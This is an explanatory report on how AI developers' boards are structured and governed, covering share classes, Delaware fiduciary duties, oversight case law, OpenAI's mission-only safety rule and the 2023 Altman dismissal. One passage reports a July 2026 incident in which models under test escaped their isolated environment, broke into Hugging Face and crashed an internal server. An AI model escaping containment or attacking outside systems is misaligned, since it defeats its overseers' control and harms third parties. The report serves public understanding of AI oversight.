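# How the boards of AI developers oversee safety and approve changes of corporate structure

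## How AI developers are owned and governed

A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind. Company law gives final authority over a company to its board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and must approve the largest decisions. In AI, those decisions can include whether to release a system that its own makers think may be dangerous, so people outside business have taken an interest in who sits on these boards and who chose them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed the usual company structure so that someone other than the investors chooses most or all of the directors. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI work inside larger companies where a few people hold most of the shareholder votes.

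### Directors, officers and stockholders

A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, sign contracts and go to court separately from the people behind it. Its owners are the stockholders. A share of stock ordinarily gives its holder a vote and a claim on money, either as dividends or as part of the price if someone buys the company. Stockholders elect directors rather than running the business themselves. The directors act together by vote as the board, and a single director has no authority to give orders. The board appoints the officers, led by the chief executive, and the officers hire the staff and manage the company from day to day. The same person can be both a director and an officer. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, while Daniela Amodei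 is president and chairs the board.

Directors owe the corporation fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of care and loyalty, but stockholders have the practical means of holding them to account. In a 2023 post on its own governance, Anthropic pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in stock. It concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability push a board towards the stockholders' financial interests, even though the law may permit directors to consider other interests.

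Two documents set a company's internal rules. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document a company files with a state, usually Delaware for large American companies. It states the company's purpose, the classes of stock it may issue and the rights of each class. Amending it normally requires approval from the board and then the stockholders. The bylaws cover procedure, such as how to call a meeting and how many directors must attend, and establish the company's committees and officer positions. Boards can often change the bylaws on their own, so people who want a safeguard to last try to put it in the charter.

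A charter can also separate votes from money by creating share classes, categories of stock with different rights. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, lists about 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares in mid-October 2026. Class B is 39% of the stock but carries about 87% of the votes on general matters. Some share classes carry only votes or only a claim on money. Anthropic (2026) reported that when it listed its shares in November 2026, seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, paid about $26.0 billion for Class N stock, which ordinarily has no votes. Anthropic's founders hold a class with votes but no claim on money.

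### Companies with a purpose besides profit

A nonprofit corporation has directors and officers but no stockholders. It may earn large profits, but it must spend them on its stated purpose and cannot distribute them to the people who control it. Because no stockholders elect the directors, they usually choose their own successors. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, oversees charitable nonprofits.

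A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit written into the charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status does not change who elects the directors. Anthropic said it added a further body because PBC status allows directors to consider the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public.

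Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which means its trustees manage property to serve an aim rather than to benefit particular people, as in an ordinary trust. The LTBT has the same aim as Anthropic, and its property is a special class of Anthropic stock, Class T, which carries votes to elect directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company.

### Who appoints whom

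OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a single board. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose returns were capped. Profit above 100 times an investor's original investment would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. An investor who put in $10 million could have received up to $1 billion. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary, so investors had a share of the profits but could not chothe company's leaders.

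The present arrangement dates from October 28, 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalization that replaced the capped-profit company with OpenAI Group PBC, removed the cap and gave all shareholders ordinary stock. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, announced that the nonprofit "remains in control". It exercises that control through voting rights, since it holds only a minority stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group PBC at the closing, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time.

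Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, agreed in its *November update* that only the OpenAI Foundation can hire the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, but described the Foundation's right to fire them as non-exclusive, meaning that another party can also remove a director. Most of the Foundation's board members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, so the people who supervise OpenAI's business are largely the people who direct it. In 2026, the Foundation announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince would also join both boards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that, as of November 2026, the only two Foundation directors who were just observers on the other board were the computer scientist Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

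Anthropic has been a for-profit company under a trust, with no nonprofit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects and can remove four of its seven directors. The founders control the election of the other three because a company they jointly own holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Buyers of Anthropic's publicly traded Class A shares get one vote per share and could not outvote the founders even if they all agreed. The trustees choose their own successors, though Anthropic's board picked the first group. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

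Other developers have no board of their own that could resist an owner. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg also controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced part of Anthropic's design to these examples. Elon Musk kept control of xAI when it bought the social network X in March 2025 and when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. He held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). His Class B shares also give him a separate right to elect a majority of the board, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains,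 and he is both chief executive and chairman. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, ended merger talks in December 2026 after special committees, groups of directors without a conflict of interest, failed to agree on a valuation and other terms, as Betz (2026) reported in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*.

SpaceX and Anthropic are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq stock exchange rules, meaning that one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Controlled companies are exempt from some requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors (directors with no tie to the company or its managers that would sway their decisions). One man can elect SpaceX's whole board, whereas Anthropic's controlling founders elect a minority of its directors.

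### Where the commercial pressure comes from

Even a board that is formally free to put safety first has to cover the company's costs. The largest are for computing power, which developers need to train new models and serve customers. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment, because it rents most of what it uses. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had signed roughly $321.4 billion of leases by the end of June that had not yet begun. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave a higher figure of $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases, and Mowshowitz put compute commitments of all kinds at roughly $800 billion.

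Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. The listing and the sale of Class N stock then brought in about $117.6 billion before fees. Together, these sums would not cover even the smallest of the lease totals, so Anthropic is counting on years of growing revenue. Rent of this kind is generally due whether or not the latest model is on sale, so a board that holds a model back for six months has to find the money elsewhere.

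Some of the pressure comes through contracts with investors. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, examined the agreements that Anthropic filed with its prospectus and found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. This gives Google influence without needing a vote. Contracts can also limit an investor's influence, as with Amazon, another large investor, which has accepted a 12% cap on its stake. Anthropic uses the notes in Rijo's title to pay rent on chips. Their interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, which delays the cost and increases it.

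OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows how a contract can limit a board's discretion. Under the older terms, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI declared that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. The terms of October 2025 extended Microsoft's access to 2032 and required an independent expert panel to verify any such declaration, Transformer reported. OpenAI also committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

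Employees of these companies are also investors in a sense, because much of their pay comes as stock. A board decision that lowers the company's value reduces what they have earned, whether or not they agree with it. Staff who dislike a decision can also leave for a competitor, which gives them leverage over directors that ordinary stockholders lack.

Competition makes all of these pressures worse. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz called this disappointing because OpenAI and others had done better. He interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow its development alone. In his reading, Anthropic wants any restraint other than letting in outside evaluators to apply across the industry. The rivals are also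 each other's customers. Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had a contract to buy $1.25 billion of computing power a month from SpaceX, which owns xAI.

People disagree about whether commercial pressure works against safety. Anthropic argued in 2023 that the two usually go together, since safety research needs frontier models to study and revenue pays for those models, but it worried about rare, extreme cases. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harms it imposes on them. The general public has no contract with an AI developer and nothing to bargain with, so a board that answers only to stockholders has little reason to give full weight to the harm a catastrophe would cause. This argument seems right, but it assumes that directors will recognise an extreme case when it arrives, even if the company needs revenue and a competitor is about to release a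 model.

### What a board can decide

A board's clearest power is to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was due to return and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

A board must also approve changes of corporate structure, such as a conversion to another legal form or a stock market listing, so it can give away its own powers. OpenAI's board unanimously approved the company's recapitalization after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

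The power to stop a model's release is newer and less settled. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It is less clear who holds this power at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate in the company's arrangements to leave such a decision to the board.

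## What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe the same two fiduciary duties when they decide whether to release a model, dismiss a chief executive or change the corporate structure. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and those it serves, rather than for themselves or whoever put them on the board. Whom a corporation serves depends on whether it is an ordinary company, a charity or a public benefit corporation. Delaware law governs these duties at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and disputes about them usually go to the state's Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide cases without juries.

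### How courts judge a decision

Directors can fall short of their duties and still win in court. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Court of Chancery opinion, Laster (2024) distinguished the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies when someone sues them. The standard of review is often much more lenient.

Judges usually review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the judge will not reconsider the decision, however badly it turned out. To win on the duty of care, a plaintiff has to prove gross negligence. The best-known board to fail this test, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), had approved the sale of its company at a two-hour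 meeting without reading the merger agreement. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of care. Most large companies now have one, so stockholders who want money from directors generally have to allege disloyalty or bad faith.

The presumption disappears if the people deciding have a conflict of interest. Suppose an AI developer's chief executive owns half of a chip supplier, and most of the developer's directors depend on him for their positions. If the developer signs a large contract with the supplier and a stockholder sues, the judge may examine the contract itself and require the directors to prove its entire fairness, meaning that both the negotiations and the price were fair.

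Since 2025, this test has been easier for companies to avoid. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that a conflicted transaction is generally safe if disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, or if disinterested stockholders vote for it.

### Stockholders' value in an ordinary company

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to maximise its long-term value for its stockholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public, but only as a means to that end.

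James McRitchie, a stockholder in Meta, tried to widen this duty. Institutions that invest across the whole economy own most of Meta's public shares, and he argued that directors who serve such investors must avoid damaging the economy, even if the damage is profitable for Meta. His complaint cited press reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems, and compared the $5 billion that Meta's board cited as safety spending with the $44 billion the company spent on share buybacks in 2021.

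Laster dismissed the case. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, whatever else those investors own. He acknowledged the problem McRitchie had described, and illustrated it with a factory that can use either a cheap, dirty process or a more expensive, clean one. With the dirty process, the owners keep all the extra profit while the neighbours suffer most of the harm. But he thought regulation was the right remedy, since companies that disliked stricter Delaware law could incorporate in another state. The harm from an AI catastrophe would also fall mostly on outsiders, and after *McRitchie* a stockholder cannot sue an ordinary company's directors merely for ignoring that harm.

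Directors may still choose to reduce harm to outsiders. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) agreed that they have no duty to do so, but objected that Laster's broad wording cast doubt on their freedom to make that choice. In practice, that freedom is considerable. A board that delayed a model because an accident could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers would be protecting the company's long-term value, and a court would almost certainly defer to its decision.

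Directors may not break the law for profit. Laster rejected the theory that a company should break the law whenever the profit exceeds the fine. Directors who knowingly released a model in violation of a safety statute would breach their duty of loyalty even if every stockholder gained.

A board has less freedom when it sells control of the company. Under *Revlon* (1986), directors of an ordinary corporation must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and judges apply "enhanced scrutiny", asking whether the directors acted reasonably. The board of an AI developer organized as an ordinary corporation could not easily choose a lower bidder for its better safety record.

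### A charity's purpose

A charity has no stockholders, so its directors serve its stated purpose instead. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family's charitable foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. The court applied the standards of company law rather than the stricter rules for trustees. The business judgment rule therefore protects a charity's directors, and a transaction in which they have a conflict of interest can stand if it is fair.

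The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), one of the two restructuring agreements, applies these principles to the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the public. They must act in support of the mission, with loyalty and care. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

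A breach of duty is hard to prove when the duty is owed to so many people with such different interests. Directors can justify a decision by humanity's interest in curing diseases sooner or by its interest in avoiding a catastrophe. They can also cite financial reasons, provided the money serves the mission. The Foundation's main asset is its stake in OpenAI Group PBC, so a decision that lowers the company's value also leaves less for the Foundation to spend on charity. *Oberly* gives no formula for choosing between the goals and the assets when they conflict.

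Directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC owe different duties in each role. California's attorney general required them to take annual training on the difference, provided by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Not For Private Gain expressed doubt that even the most conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles separate.

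### Three interests in a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to run the company in a way that "balances the pecuniary interests of the stockholders" with the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and the benefit stated in its charter. The law does not rank or weight these three interests, so a board can say it is balancing them whether it nearly always puts profit first or nearly always puts safety first.

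Section 365 also contains a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the law treats directors as having met their duties. The decision must be informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is very easy to meet, because it is enough that one sensible person could have agreed. Directors owe no duty to individual members of the public who would gain from the stated benefit or suffer from the company's conduct, so only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over a failure to balance these interests. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, which matters at AI companies because a director's shares can be worth a great deal.

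The first ruling on these duties came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash, and it was about to fall short. Two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered new money in exchange for the right to convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 funding round. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company.

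Holders of more than half of the stock objected to the deal and demanded a vote. The chief executive and the company's lawyers had also recommended a vote (Glover and Korn, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*). The special committee in charge approved the deal without one, and stockholders sued its members.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the suit. He held that *Revlon*'s exclusive focus on stockholders' value cannot apply to a PBC, because it contradicts the duty to balance. He then applied the safe harbour. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee members had no conflict and complained only that the committee had not searched hard enough for better offers. Cook suggested that, even under enhanced scrutiny, they would have needed to show an unreasonable failure to learn about all three interests, not just the stockholders'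 financial interest. He interpreted the "sound judgment" condition as a ban on waste, which in practice means giving something away for nothing, and MPower had received cash it badly needed.

The ruling helps a PBC's board that accepts a lower price for the sake of safety. It would equally help a board that sacrificed safety for a higher price, as long as the directors were informed and had no conflict. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, concluded that a board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm, warned that PBC status is "not a free pass" and advised directors to document clearly that they had considered the relevant interests. Recording that a board discussed safety is much easier than showing that safety affected the outcome.

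A better-prepared plaintiff might still have more success. Glover and Korn pointed out that the stockholders had made large concessions and had not used their right to inspect MPower's records before suing. Cook also left open whether judges should apply a modified form of enhanced scrutiny when a public benefit corporation sells control, under which they would review whether the directors balanced competing interests reasonably.

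Anthropic's directors work under this balancing rule. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the company's structure as its outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form "allows" the board to pursue the public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. Section 365 does not specify when the public benefit must take priority.

### The duty to oversee risk

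The business judgment rule protects directors' decisions, but a board can also fail by never learning of a problem that requires a decision. *Caremark* (1996) concerned a health-care company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He saw little evidence that Caremark's directors had failed to do so, and wrote that a claim of such a failure is possibly the hardest kind to win in corporate law.

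The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A plaintiff must show either that the directors made no good-faith attempt to create a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it produced, including obvious warnings ("red flags"). The plaintiff has to prove bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. But bad faith is a breach of the duty of loyalty, so the charter clause that excuses directors from damages for carelessness does not protect them.

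For years, almost all such suits failed early, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria in its products killed three people, and the company had to recall everything and close its plants. Managers had known of contamination for years. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report bad test results to it. Blue Bell replied that it had complied with food safety regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit continue, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream company and that the directors themselves therefore had to make some effort to monitor it.

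The Court of Chancery took the same approach to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly and left managers to decide which problems to report. After the first crash, in October 2018, directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The second crash came less than five months later. The judge allowed stockholders to pursue claims both that the board had no system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the warning from the first crash. The case settled for $237.5 million.

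These were early rulings, in which judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and neither court later found a director liable. The rulings still changed what boards do, because the stockholders had relied heavily on the companies' own minutes. When several years of minutes contain no mention of safety, a judge can infer that directors did not discuss it.

### Is catastrophic AI risk "mission critical"?

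A company that does little besides build and sell AI resembles Blue Bell in that a disaster caused by its product could destroy the business. Legal scholars have debated a closely related question, whether the stricter oversight cases extend to environmental and social risks. Roy Shapira's *Mission Critical ESG and the Scope of Director Oversight Duties* (2022) argues that they can when those risks are central to a company's business. On that reasoning, an AI developer's board would need its own regular source of information about dangerous capabilities, and could not wait for managers to mention them. Stephen Bainbridge's *Don't Compound the Caremark Mistake by Extending It to ESG Oversight* (2022) argues that *Caremark* was itself a mistake and that judges should not extend it from legal compliance to risk management in general.

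The central question for AI is whether directors can breach their duty of loyalty by failing to monitor a danger that no law covers. The main precedent against holding them liable involves SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to get into its customers' networks. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against its directors, although cybersecurity was central to the business and the board had gone more than two years without a briefing on it. The stockholders had not shown that the company broke any law, and the judge was reluctant to treat poor management of a business risk as bad faith.

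AI developers now have more laws to obey. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53, a California statute, if it fails to follow its own Frontier Governance Framework. A board that did not try to find out whether the company was following the framework would therefore be much closer to Blue Bell's position than to SolarWinds's. But the framework is narrower than OpenAI's older safety policy and largely covers models released to outside users, so it may miss some dangers that arise inside the company.

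An incident in July 2026 exposed this gap. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the AI agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. These look like red flags, but a plaintiff would have to show that the directors knew of them or had no system for learning of them. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the SSC had been told before the attack. Anthropic and Meta have had less serious incidents of the same kind.

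Stockholders bring oversight suits on the company's behalf to recover money it has lost. A near miss that costs the company little gives them little to recover, however dangerous it was for everyone else. Under current law, catastrophic AI risk is probably mission critical where it overlaps with a legal obligation and could ruin the company. Where it mostly threatens outsiders and no statute applies, both *McRitchie* and the SolarWinds ruling suggest that it is not.

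### OpenAI's mission-only rule

Most decisions of OpenAI Group PBC's board fall under the balancing rule in section 365. Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that this default would leave directors with no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the charter changed it. The charter now does so for one category of decision, "safety and security issues", on which directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this a condition of not opposing the recapitalization.

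OpenAI's mission-only rule uses a technique that Laster described in *McRitchie*. Delaware law lets a company's founders write a narrower purpose into its charter or restrict how its directors may use their powers, and Laster drafted sample clauses that would have imposed the duties McRitchie wanted. Such a clause must not contradict a statute. A critic could object that OpenAI's does, because section 365 requires every PBC's board to balance competing interests, while OpenAI's charter forbids balancing on safety. OpenAI would probably answer that section 141(a), which California's memorandum cites, allows a charter to vary how a board runs the company. *Drakes Landing* did not involve such a clause. It is also uncertain whether the section 365 safe harbour protects directors who follow the mission-only rule, because the safe harbour covers decisions that involve balancing.

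A larger uncertainty is what counts as a safety and security issue. Under the restructuring agreements, every decision that members of the SSC make in that role counts, so a decision on whether to halt a model's release clearly qualifies. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the term beyond that. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission. It has also asked whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

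Many ordinary business decisions also affect safety. A board might divide computing power between safety research and products, or sign a lease so expensive that the company could not afford to delay its next model. If directors classify the lease as a financial matter, they can weigh stockholders' interests when they sign it, but they may then have few options when a safety issue arises. Whoever classifies a decision therefore has considerable influence over which duty applies.

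Even where the rule clearly applies, it does not always favour caution. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and OpenAI states in its published principles for carrying out this mission that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective. A director could sincerely believe that falling behind a less careful rival would be bad for humanity. The rule excludes certain reasons for a decision, but outsiders can rarely check which reasons a director had.

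Not For Private Gain judged in September 2026 that OpenAI was "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident. The incident is evidence of poor safety practice, but it is weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule binds directors and employees made the known decisions. Establishing a breach would require knowing what the directors decided and whether they considered money.

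### One release decision under four standards

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a new model ready. Outside evaluators report that a determined user could get help from it with a biological weapon, and they recommend three more months of work on its safeguards. A rival is about to launch a similar model, and waiting would cost the developer $2 billion in profit. For illustration, assume that an immediate release carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing society $10 trillion, and that the extra work would remove that risk.

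An ordinary company's directors would compare the $2 billion with the company's own expected losses. Even if the disaster bankrupted the company, the most stockholders could lose is the $500 billion it is worth, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster gives them an expected loss of $0.5 billion. Releasing the model would therefore make stockholders $1.5 billion better off on average, while the expected loss to society would be $10 billion, five times the profit at stake. The board could still choose to wait, perhaps because it distrusted such estimates or valued its reputation, and the business judgment rule would protect either choice.

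A charity's directors would start from the $10 billion. On these figures they should wait, because $2 billion could hardly buy enough good to make up for it. The rival makes their decision harder. If its model is equally dangerous and will be on sale anyway, waiting might prevent only a small part of the expected harm. If its safeguards are worse, directors might conclude that an early release would do good by drawing users away from the rival. They would need evidence for that, because every company in a race can make the same argument.

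Directors of a PBC would have to consider both sets of figures, but the law doesn't say how to weigh a dollar for stockholders against a dollar of harm to the public. They could release the model or wait. A stockholder who sued would be unlikely to win unless the directors had a conflict of interest or had failed to inform themselves properly, for example by not reading the evaluators' report.

Under OpenAI's mission-only rule, directors would not consider the stockholders' $2 billion. Managers could still argue that the company needs the revenue to pay for safety research and stay at the frontier. Directors may consider that argument, since it concerns the mission, but they should ask whether three months of lost profit would prevent the research. OpenAI's principles also commit it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI first.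 That commitment might apply to a careful rival, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that it is not in the company's charter and so does not legally bind the company.

All of this assumes the evaluators' report reached the board. If managers had withheld it and released the model, the business judgment rule would have no board decision to protect. After a disaster, stockholders would ask whether the directors had ever set up a way for such reports to reach the board.

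## Dismissing the chief executive at OpenAI in November 2023

Directors who think their chief executive is misleading them can demand better information or dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back four days later. Few boards have formally been freer to dismiss a chief executive, because no stockholder could vote the directors out and most of them had no financial stake in the company.

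### The vote

Six people sat on the board of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that then controlled the capped-profit company. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman.

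Sutskever had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* contains extracts from his pretrial testimony under oath in October 2025. He said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession. At the request of the three independent directors, he compiled a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

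In its public announcement, OpenAI (2023) accused Altman of a lack of candour that had hindered the board's work, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair, but the board expected him to stay at the company.

The nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI's activities and could legally dismiss Altman without proving misconduct, consulting staff or warning investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, later testified about the customs of nonprofit boards as a paid expert for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his view that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

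### Four days of negotiation

Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cited a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of the dismissal. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied the computing power for its models. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand, and that he could not get a clear explanation from the board afterwards. He worried that OpenAI's employees would leave in large numbers. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues.

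The directors looked for a solution that did not involve Altman. Sutskever recalled that over the weekend they discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He did not know which side had proposed it. He opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

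By Sunday, November 19, talks on Altman's return had stalled over the board. The directors replaced Murati, the interim chief executive, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Murati had championed Altman's reinstatement while in that role, and that Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

On Monday, Microsoft announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and assured OpenAI's other employees of jobs too. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, more than 750 employees, nearly the entire staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. They wanted the board to quit. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed a letter supporting Altman's return.

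The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for outside investors to buy some of its employees' shares, which were otherwise hard to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that during the crisis investors were pulling out of the sale and considering valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned, and closed in February 2024. The buyer, the investment firm Thrive Capital, paid a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

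The board agreed on November 21 to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman did not immediately regain his own seat, but he had influence over who would supervise him. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, reported that Altman's conditions for returning included the departure of the old board and a new one that he would vet with Nadella's approval. Jurors in Musk's lawsuit saw text messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors.

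### Conflicting accounts

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman had led to the dismissal. They found that the board's announcement had accurately described its reasons and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but had hurried, had not investigated fully and had not given Altman a chance to respond. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board then declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board.

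OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) pointed out, so outsiders cannot check these findings against the evidence. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Even so, the summary was more favorable to the former directors than one written only to clear Altman would have been, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal does little to show whether they were right to dismiss him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing compels it to.

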